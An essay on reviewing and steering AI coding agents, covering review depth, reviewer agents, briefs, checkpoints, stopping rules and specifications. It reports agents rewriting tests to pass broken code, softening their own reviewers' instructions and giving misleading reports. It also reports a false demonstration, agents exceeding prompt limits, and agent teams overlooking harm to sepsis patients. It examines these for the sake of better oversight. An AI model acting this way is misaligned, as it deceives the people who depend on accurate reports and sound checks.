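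His best argument comes from how he works rather than how many faults he finds. On large tasks he usually discards everything from the first session and starts again. The second session goes better with the same model because he now understands the problem and can steer the agent. This makes sense for open-ended work, where people often learn what they want from the first version and would miss that if they never looked at it closely.

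His complaint about size also has some support. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites studies that found maintainers merged larger agent pull requests less often. One of those studies found this pattern for every agent it examined.

The drawback is that large tasks still take Brasil days, as they did before he had agents. The rule also holds agents' code to a stricter standard than programmers apply to most software. Hardly anyone has read the code of the operating system or compiler they depend on. But other people maintain those programs, and millions of users have exposed their faults. Last night's refund code may have no maintainer except the person deciding whether to read it.

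### Matching review to the stakes

Osmani thinks how much review code needs should depend on what happens if it breaks, how long it will be used and how many people need to understand it. A prototype for a dozen users may need only good tests and a quick look. For code that handles payments, he wants tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows that part of the system. He also wants a person to remain responsible for every merge.

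The rule for when an agent should ask a question can be adapted to reading. Finding faults by reading is worth the time when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance of a serious fault, r is the chance that the reader would catch it, L is the cost of letting it through and c is the cost of reading. Suppose that a payment change has a 5% chance of a fault that would take 40 hours to put right, and that a reader would catch half of such faults. Reading it saves an average of one hour, so it is worth 20 minutes. If the worst fault in a change to a help page would take an hour to fix, reading that page saves an average of 1.5 minutes on the same assumptions.

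Many projects already review some types of agent changes less often than others. Among projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69% of agents' test changes were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share was between 8% and 14% for every type. The unreviewed share of agents' work also fell over time, so projects were not simply giving up on review.

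However, skipping the tests may be a mistake, especially for a team that relies on them so that it can read less code. Osmani recommends reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent can break something and then rewrite the test to expect the broken behaviour.

Sorting changes by stakes has other weaknesses. Someone has to recognise a risky change before reading it, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. An agent told to "make it good" may also put a help page edit and a payment rule change in the same pull request. And because the formula counts only faults, it could justify leaving each of 200 small changes unread, even though nobody would then understand the system they produce.

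Osmani's most extreme example is Kun Chen, an experienced engineer who works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day. If he read them all in an eight-hour day, he would have 12 minutes for each. Chen has largely stopped reading code, but he does much of the thinking beforehand by writing detailed plans, and an automated gate checks every change. Osmani finds this reasonable for someone in Chen's position but warns against copying it on a team with many users.

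### Testing in place of reading

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu says he is comfortable shipping unreviewed code because he spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a processor design company that did so. When he left in 2013, Centaur had about 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines running tests around the clock. Most of the machines generated new random tests, and the rest repeated tests that had found bugs before. Engineers asked for a review only when something seemed especially tricky. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

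A group at Centaur once read all the code as an experiment and, as Luu recalls, found only a handful of bugs. He estimates that typical software companies, which rely on review, ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person. The estimate is rough, but it gives reason to doubt that skipping review is necessarily riskier.

Luu sees the same approach as a basis for "software factories", in which agents produce far more code than people could read and automated tests determine what ships. The writer and podcaster Conor Bronsdon already works similarly. "I don't read code anymore," he writes in *My Robot Army* (2026). He sets the task and its limits. An agent writes the change and runs quick automatic checks, and models from other companies review it. A lead model then verifies their findings, repeats the checks on the final version and decides whether it is ready. Questions that need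 human judgment go to him. But he thinks people should still read truly critical code.

Centaur is an imperfect precedent for not reading agents' code. Its designers wrote their own code, so at least one person understood each part even without review. If a software factory drops review, no person has read the code at all. Testing also took 55% of Centaur's effort, by Luu's estimate, so without it the company could have put 2.2 times as much into development. Agents greatly reduce the effort of testing, but the tests they write without detailed direction are still poor.

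### When nobody has decided what the software should do

A processor has to run existing programs correctly, so its designers know most of the right answers in advance. Luu rejects the idea that this makes chips a special case. He says he has tried the method on every kind of software that people told him it couldn't handle, and it worked each time. His claim is believable if it is about finding bugs, but a test can reveal a bug only if someone has decided what the software should do.

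Suppose the hotel tells a software factory to make cancellations good. The agents generate a million random bookings and confirm that no refund exceeds what the guest paid, that no room has two guests on the same night and that nothing crashes. One agent also decides that a guest who misses the first night loses the whole booking. The software applies this rule every time, so all the tests pass. More tests wouldn't help, because the agents would write them to expect the same rule. Nobody asked the manager, who might have preferred to hold the room until noon the next day.

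Luu writes that for almost any real task, some solutions that pass a strict test of correctness are better than others. He also finds that his agent loops do much less useful work when he leaves them alone for several days than when he checks on them daily.

The manager could discover the rule without reading the code, either by trying a few cancellations or by reading a plain list of the agents' decisions. Most managers would understand either more easily than a pull request. The advantage of code is that it contains every rule, including those for situations that the manager wouldn't think to try and the agents might leave off the list. A person still has to judge the choices about unsettled behaviour, but reading every line is often a slow way to find them.

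### Agents that review agents

Bronsdon's method depends on reviewer agents, and in practice the alternative is often no review. Osmani reports Anthropic's claim that its review tool raised the share of its pull requests receiving a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Agents also don't get tired after reviewing many changes in a day, as people do.

Ryan Greenblatt writes in an article for Redwood Research that a separate run of a model gives him a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he asks it to be critical and ignore the existing descriptions. On harder work he found four limits. An agent that launches its own reviewer sometimes writes instructions that make the review gentler. A misleading report by the worker can also convince the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt has told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that occurred. Reviewers are much more likely to miss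 cheating if nobody tells them what kind to look for. And because runs that cheat accomplish less but look better, a reviewer's opinion of the quality can have surprisingly little to do with real progress.

That last problem is especially bad when a reviewer picks the best of several attempts. If two of ten runs cheat and therefore look best, the reviewer will always pick one that cheated.

A person, or a program outside the worker's control, should write the reviewer's instructions and name the shortcuts to look for. The reviewer should start with an empty context window so that it doesn't pick up the worker's assumptions by following its reasoning. This helps less if the reviewer first reads the worker's glowing summary.

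Another remedy is to use a different model. If each of three reviewers misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent, all three will miss only

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. If they all have the same blind spots, they will still miss 30%. Reviewers built on one model are probably closer to the second case, though Bronsdon acknowledges that models from different companies can make the same mistake.

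Osmani's main evidence for variety is an engineer's comparison of four review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% came from only one tool, and none came from all four. He concludes that different tools complement each other, but so little overlap could also mean that they miss most faults. Suppose that two reviewers each find 100 real faults and only five are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 5% of the first one's faults. If that is its success rate on all faults, there are about 2,000 in total, and the two have found 195. The overlap could also be low because the tools specialise, as Osmani believes, or because many of the flags are false alarms, and the overlap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

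Making reviewers run the code may help more than getting more opinions. When Luu asked agents when a bug had been introduced, their answer was completely wrong about half the time, even after several independent analyses. Telling them to test the answer by running code removed most of the errors. That worked better than having agents check one another's analyses, and doing both seemed to work best. He also gets better results when he tells some reviewers to take a contrary view. These are one programmer's observations, but they fit Greenblatt's experience that a reviewer is easy to persuade with words.

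### Diffusion of responsibility

Adding reviewers can also create a problem familiar from human organisations, where everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with a danger. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of no less than

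(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

It was therefore impossible to meet both targets, and the instructions didn't say which mattered more. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Mythos Preview than for single agents running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

In the transcripts, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix it once they had noticed. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled statistically for these three behaviours, 84% of the single agents' advantage disappeared. That doesn't prove the behaviours caused the gap, but it is consistent with diffusion of responsibility.

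Review did not reliably solve the problem, whether it was done by dedicated reviewers, by coders checking each other's work or by the manager. Adding instructions to consider the safety of the whole system did not make any of the three reliable. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. The document seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious. It did little to make agents test more or notice more harm.

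The results were less clear on a task to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the three behaviours explained less of the difference. All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose both programming tasks because earlier work had found a gap there. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one, although nothing in the instructions required it. The person who set the sepsis task could have made that choice in one sentence, by saying which target to relax.

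## How to make an open-ended task checkable and steerable

Before an agent starts, a person can decide which target to relax, what must stay the same, what counts as finished and when to give up. If the person writes these decisions down, the agent doesn't have to guess them and nobody has to look for them in the finished code. Much of the advice on how to do this comes from companies that sell coding agents and seldom publish measurements to support it. Independent researchers have tested some of the practices, with mixed results.

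Suppose someone owns a food-logging app with five screens (Today, Add food, History, Goals and Settings) and wants to tell an agent to "improve the quality of this codebase". The app and its numbers are made up.

### Exploring before committing

Willison (2025), in *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, recommends starting any project with a prototype that shows whether its main requirements can be met. At that stage he asks the model for options. For production code he gives exact instructions, sometimes specifying the name and inputs of a single function.

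A prototype can show that an idea won't work, or that the owner doesn't want it, before anyone plans it in detail. It often takes only minutes to make. The main danger is that the rough version will seem good enough to keep, so it belongs on a branch that the owner intends to delete. The evidence comes from one programmer's experience with the models of early 2025, but prototypes have become quicker to make since.

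With an existing codebase, the agent can explore by running the app and surveying its problems without editing anything. Asking only what could be improved tends to bring generic suggestions, so the owner asks for at most eight problems, each with a measurement or a failing example. The two that stand out are a History screen that takes 3.8 seconds to open for someone with two years of entries, and calorie totals that differ between Today and History on some days. The totals differ because the code adds up calories in four places, and two of those round each food before adding. Three foods of 100.4 calories then come to 300 on one screen and 301 on the other. The agent also suggests renaming folders, replacing the database library and writing 400 more tests, but the owner drops these because they wouldn't solve any user's problem.

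### Plans and the people who approve them

Claude Code, Codex and other agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and describes its intended changes before editing anything. This lets a person catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study of 16,991 agent runs in which good plans helped agents resolve issues, but poor plans were worse than none, and agents frequently departed from their instructions.

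People also approve plans without understanding them. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and five had done this. One of the five read at most a page of a plan before accepting it, and once skipped a section that would have saved half an hour during deployment.

One research tool divides a plan into parts a developer can challenge separately. It lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, the agent's decisions with the alternatives it rejected, and what is out of scope. Each phase of the plan ends with pass-or-fail criteria, some of which only a human may tick off.

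In the experiment, 16 developers planned one feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising the plan averaged 18.0 minutes with the tool and 8.2 without it. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help. They kept 31 of the 33 commitments that developers added through the tool, but only 11 of 18 in ordinary plan mode. The comparison is rough because developers asked for different things in the two conditions, and six of the seven broken commitments in plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages.

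Developers were more willing to let the agent work alone after using the tool, but they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. In seven of the 32 sessions, they didn't question or change anything. So a better plan format seems to help people who have an objection, but may make others overconfident.

In its plan for the food-logging app, the agent assumes that History is slow because it loads every entry at once. The agent marks this assumption as untested, so the owner asks for a measurement before the agent builds anything.

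### A brief with numbers

The owner can now replace "improve the quality of this codebase" with a task that has a defined end. This brief is part of the illustration.

| Line of the brief | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| On 40 sample days, Today and History show the same calorie total, rounded after adding | Tidier code whose totals still disagree |
| One function adds up calories, and the four old versions are gone | A new function beside the old ones, which the app still uses |
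| History opens in under 1.0 second with two years of entries (median of 20 tries on the owner's phone) and shows every entry | A lucky measurement, or speed gained by hiding old entries |
| The other three screens, the stored data and the export file stay the same | A redesign or a risky data conversion |
| Edits stay in the folders for Today, History and calorie totals, with no new libraries | Changes to unrelated code, such as login |
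| At most eight rounds of 150 changed lines each, and at most 100 lines of net growth | A pull request too large to read, or a codebase that quadruples |
| At most 15 new tests, and the agent cannot edit the owner's tests | Thousands of tests, or a weakened test |
| Stop when every check passes, after eight rounds, or after two rounds without a measurable gain. "Nothing worth changing" is acceptable if measurements support it | Editing for the sake of editing |
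| Ask before any other change that users would notice, and log smaller choices | Decisions that the owner never hears about |

The size limits allow at most 8 × 150 = 1,200 changed lines, which would take four hours to read at 300 lines an hour. An owner with one free hour should allow only 300 lines. The agent should stay within the limit but not try to minimise the line count, since it could compress the code until nobody could read it.

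The brief's main drawback is that it leaves out most of what quality could mean, including security and accessibility. The agent may notice a worse problem in Settings that it has no permission to fix. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) describe a simple remedy from their own projects, which is to have the agent record such problems without fixing them.

Stating the scope of a task can help keep an agent within it. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues that tested this directly with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. When the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope, the agent never went beyond the request. When the researchers removed only that statement, the agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. The pilot used one agent with one model, GLM-4.6, so the size of the effect may differ for other agents and models.

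Concrete examples also seem to help agents more than general statements do. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five bug-fixing tasks, varying the amount of detail in the task descriptions. A bare "user story", which states what a user needs and why, cost 29.7% more than a full specification. Leaving out only the acceptance scenarios, which describe a situation, an action and the expected result, added 7.0% to the number of steps. Leaving out the general success criteria made no measurable difference. In the food-logging app, "totals are consistent" is a success criterion, while "given three foods of 100.4 calories, both screens show 301" is an acceptance scenario.

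The extra detail reduced the number of steps but didn't raise the success rate. This is weak evidence against adding detail, because the model already solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time. At the highest reasoning effort, leaving out the scenarios added only 2.1% to the number of steps.

### Small steps and checkpoints

Small steps make it easier to find the change that broke something and to undo it. In the food-logging app, the agent could add the new calorie function, switch Today to it, switch History to it, and then delete the old versions. The app works after each step. Working this way adds some overhead, and it suits some jobs badly, such as a change to the format of stored data, which may leave the app unusable halfway through.

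A checkpoint is a pause at which the person can redirect the work. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that agents should pause where the possible approaches diverge, so that people aren't left only to accept or reject a finished result. They propose this as a research goal and don't test it.

Regular checkpoints limit how long an agent can build on a mistake. If it takes one wrong turn at a random moment in a ten-hour run, it will work in the wrong direction for five hours on average. Checkpoints every two hours reduce this to one hour. The four extra checks, at ten minutes each, would take 40 minutes of the owner's time and save the agent an average of four hours. That's worthwhile if the app has to ship in the morning, but not if agent time is cheap and nobody is waiting.

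Evidence that human approval works is thin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates it as only pointing in a favourable direction, and the author's own approval queue failed. The paper suggests auditing each approval step to check whether the reviewer gets the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every route to the action, and whether the agent needs fresh approval if it modifies the proposal.

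By contrast, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had Codex write all of a product's code, with few checks that could block a merge. The team reasoned that agents produce so much work that waiting does more harm than correcting mistakes later. This makes sense when mistakes are easy to correct, as they might be in an internal test product. It would be a bad way to change how the food-logging app stores two years of someone's records.

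### A log of the agent's choices

No brief covers everything, so the agent will still make some choices for the owner. A decision log lists them so the owner doesn't have to infer them from the code. An entry for the app might read, "Days with no food show a dash. The alternative was to show 0. To undo this, change one line." The owner can read twenty such entries in a few minutes. It makes sense to log anything that users could notice or that would take more than an hour to reverse.

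For complex work, Lopopolo's team keeps plans in the codebase with a log of progress and decisions, partly so that later agents can find them. The team's report doesn't measure how much the logs help. Their main weakness is that an agent won't log a choice if it never considered an alternative. To find these unlogged choices, the owner can have a separate agent compare the old and new versions and list every difference a user could see.

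### Knowing when to stop

Gricha's agent had no way to report that the code needed no further changes. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on bug reports about code that was already correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. When the prompt explicitly told them to edit the code, these rates fell to 56.5% and 36.5%. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first was not enough unless the prompt also allowed them to change nothing. Allowing this did not make them worse at fixing real bugs.

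Agents can also stop too soon. When the researchers put a faulty fix in place first, Sonnet 4.6 made a meaningful edit in only 29.3% of cases and resolved the issue in 8.7%. This is why the brief calls for measurements with any claim that nothing is worth changing.

An agent may also keep editing after saying it has finished. On the student projects, Jiang and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 changed code in 71.7% of the turns where it seemed to say no change was needed. They identified those statements by keyword, so some may have referred to only part of the code. A harness can avoid this ambiguity by checking whether any files changed.

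Ending a bug-fix run as soon as the tests pass can help one agent and hurt another. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined a rule that ends a run once the tests have passed twice. The rule lowered the success rate of one harness, SWE-agent, by 2.8 percentage points, because the agent would otherwise have changed its code after that point in 40% of runs and repaired more than it broke. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes did more harm than good, and the rule raised the success rate by 0.9 percentage points.

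With an open-ended goal, it makes more sense to stop when the gains become too small to matter. Suppose History's opening time falls from 3.8 seconds to 1.6, 1.2, 1.18 and 1.17 over four rounds, and repeated measurements of the same version differ by 0.05 seconds. The last two gains are smaller than the noise, so the run ends and the agent reports that it missed the 1.0-second target. If the brief didn't let the agent stop short of the target, the agent would be under pressure to cheat, for example by showing an empty list first and loading the entries afterwards.

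*Verify*, a short practitioner guide, lists four options for a stopping rule. The first is to ask the agent in the prompt to run a check and keep trying. A stricter option is a goal condition that a separate evaluator tests after each step. The other two are a stop hook and a reviewer agent.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends using a goal condition for tasks with a verifiable end. In its example, the goal is a homepage score of at least 90, and the agent is limited to five tries. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which has this feature, and the article contains no measurements of how well it works. The article also sensibly advises testing a large run on a small part of the work first, to see what it will cost.

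Agents keep to limits more reliably when software enforces them. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), agents with limits only in their prompts often exceeded them, and one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30. A comparable system that enforced its limits in code stayed within them. Abdo and Brom also relied on instructions, including a rule to stop work if any files changed that were not listed in a task. The agent in charge recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four. Carrying on may sometimes have been reasonable, since most of the 11 came from the researchers' own requests or from the computing environment, but the agent decided when the rule applied.

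### Checking the finished work

For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends having the agent write a test that reproduces the bug and confirm that the test fails for the expected reason. The agent then saves the test and repairs the code, while a script blocks edits to test files so that the agent can't make a test pass by weakening it. Anthropic suggests ways to measure the benefit, such as review time, but its guidance includes no results.

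A locked test can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a person has to check whether an agent's own tests capture what was wanted. The food app's owner could check five of the 40 sample days with a calculator. Because the agent can't correct a locked test, it should be able to report one it thinks is wrong.

The next check is to use the product. Willison considers this the one job a developer cannot hand over: "If you haven't seen it run, it's not a working system." The owner installs the new version on a phone, loads a copy of two years of entries and opens History. It might open in 0.9 seconds and then stutter on every scroll, which none of the tests would reveal. The owner should do this in person, because an agent's demonstration can be false. Codex gave Dan Luu a false one when he asked for proof of a bug's cause.

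The easiest check is to ask what the agent left undone, since Ryan Greenblatt found that agents usually admit to skipped work when asked. The question should cover each line of the brief and come in a separate message after the run. In the experiment by Felder and colleagues, one developer told the agent in the plan to finish by comparing its work with every requirement, but it never did. Another agent passed every test of its feature but had stopped before making the planned web and mobile changes, which asking might have revealed in a minute. An agent can't report problems it hasn't noticed, so the other two checks are still needed.

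### Whether to specify everything first

Specification-driven development takes written goals much further. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes it as writing a specification before using AI to write code and treating the specification as the "source of truth", though she notes that the definition is still changing. Tools for it include GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro.

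*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public code repositories. The 21 practitioners interviewed, eight of whom had made tools for spec-driven development, used the method selectively and mainly for new features. They reported that agents became more reliable but that planning and review took more work. Many specifications also included details of the code itself, which may help the agent but go out of date as the code changes.

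Writing detailed specifications can make the work much slower. Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) describes a developer who removed a feature from his own go-kart app and rebuilt it in two parts with Spec Kit. The first part produced 2,577 lines of documents for 689 lines of code. Together, the two parts took about 57 minutes of agent time and five and a half hours of review. When he built the feature with short prompts and small steps, it took 8 minutes of agent time and 24 minutes of review and testing. The specified version therefore took about 12 times as long, or 8 times excluding two hours of reading that he thought might have been unnecessary. It also had an obvious bug that no specification would have prevented. However, this was one small feature that he had built before, so he knew exactly what he wanted and a specification had little to clarify.

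The Haskell for all post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes the assumption that a specification is simpler than the code it describes. If a specification has to be as detailed as the code, writing it saves no work.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs and only has to be good enough for the person who wants one. In symbols, let P be the set of programs that satisfy the specification and A the set that the owner would accept. The specification is sufficient when

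P ⊆ A

or when the owner would be happy with every program it allows. "History opens in under 1.0 second" is insufficient because it allows a program that hides old entries. Adding "and shows every entry" excludes that program but still leaves the agent free to choose how to store and load the data. How long a specification needs to be therefore depends on how much its owner cares about. The criticism is strongest for software where hundreds of small details matter.

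A small experiment suggests that detailed specifications help reviewers trace faults to requirements but don't help them find more faults. In InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, five reviewers looked for faults in AI-written banking software. They found about half of the faults whether or not they had a specification, and took 48 minutes with one and 27 without. With a specification, they linked 81% of their findings to a particular requirement. Those links could matter to a bank that has to justify its decisions to a regulator, but they are hardly worth an extra 21 minutes for a food diary. Specifications also improved a weaker model's results on this task by about 21 percentage points and a strong model's by about two, though the samples were small.

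The form of a specification may matter as much as its length. In *Skeleton Coding* (2026), agents rebuilding existing programs passed more tests when they started from a skeleton of the program's structure than from a description of its behaviour. But the researchers derived the skeletons from finished programs, which don't exist when someone is building something new. *CodeSpec* (2026) reports that executable specifications raised the share of tests passed to 49.9%, from 41.1% with Claude Code running the same model. The next-best approach reached 46.1%, and the margins of error overlap.

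O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* puts the lowest total cost at a moderate amount of specification, with enough examples to make the intent clear and enough automatic checks that a person doesn't have to judge everything. The food app's brief is an attempt at this. A bank would need a more detailed brief, while a weekend experiment could use a shorter one.

### Goals that people recognise only when they see them

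Critics also compare specification-driven development to "waterfall", an older method in which a team settles all the requirements before writing any code. *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* (Brooker, 2026) calls this a misconception. Brooker (2025) describes specification as a loop, in which people build up the specification in conversation as they respond to each version. Brooker works for Amazon Web Services, which sells Kiro, but the point is good. It also means that an early specification will be wrong wherever the owner hasn't yet formed a preference.

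Willison, for example, asked an agent for a web page listing the history of his software tools. After inspecting the data behind it, he changed his mind about what to include. Once he could see the page, he reversed the order of each tool's changes and then moved the most recently modified tools to the top. The job took 17 minutes and cost 61 cents. Writing down those preferences in advance would probably have taken longer, if he could have done it at all.

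One way to tell which kind of goal a person has is to ask them, before they see any version, to describe a failure clearly enough for a stranger to recognise it. The owner of the food-logging app can do this for a slow History screen. If the owner also wants adding a meal to "feel effortless", the number of taps is a poor proxy, because a screen that guesses the meal after one tap and is often wrong would be infuriating. For this goal, the set A doesn't exist yet, so no specification can be sufficient. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, recommending that people who are still exploring or deciding work prompt by prompt, and that those who know what the finished result should look like use goal conditions.

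The owner can steer towards such a goal in steps:

1. Fix whatever is already settled, such as the format of stored data and a limit of two hours for the whole exercise.
2. Ask for three rough versions that differ in a stated way. One might open with a search box, one with recent meals and one with the camera.
3. Log the same three real meals in each version before reading the agent's descriptions of them.
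4. Choose one and describe a specific moment that went badly, such as "I had to scroll to find coffee, which I drink every day." The agent changes only that.
5. Compare the result with the previous version, which stays available. Stop when the previous version wins twice in a row or the time runs out.
6. Turn any preference that has become clear into a check, such as "the ten most frequent foods appear without scrolling".

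Comparing versions prevents the drift that comes from repeatedly asking for something better, because the owner can always keep the old one. Kadam's finding that choosing among several attempts mostly matched or beat repeated revision supports the second step, although that study measured code quality, not people's taste. The method takes three times as much agent work at the start and up to two hours of the owner's attention. The comparison can also mislead, because three versions from one model may be too alike. A design the owner likes at first may also annoy other people after several days of use, so an app with many users needs some of them to try it too.

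### Turning corrections into rules

Someone who runs agents every day will make the same corrections again and again. Instead of continuing to do this, Lopopolo's team improves the tools, documents and automatic checks around the model, which it calls harness engineering. When review comments or users' bug reports reveal a problem, the team records the lesson in the documentation. If that isn't enough, it writes a program that rejects code breaking the rule and gives the agent instructions for fixing it.

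The engineers learned to keep the main instruction file to about 100 lines that point to other documents. An earlier, much longer file left less room for the task and quickly went out of date. They used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Background agents now look for code that breaks the team's rules and propose small fixes. A person can review most of these in under a minute.

A team that grew from three to seven engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months and ended up with roughly a million lines of code. The engineers estimate that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the estimate because it sells Codex. Lopopolo warns that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and that the team doesn't yet know whether such a codebase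 will stay coherent over years.

The owner of the food-logging app can use the same idea on a much smaller scale. A short script could reject any change that adds up calories outside the one approved function, which would keep Today and History from showing different totals again. But a rule can become outdated. If the app later needs a separate estimate for restaurant meals, the script will reject good code until someone remembers why the rule exists and updates it.
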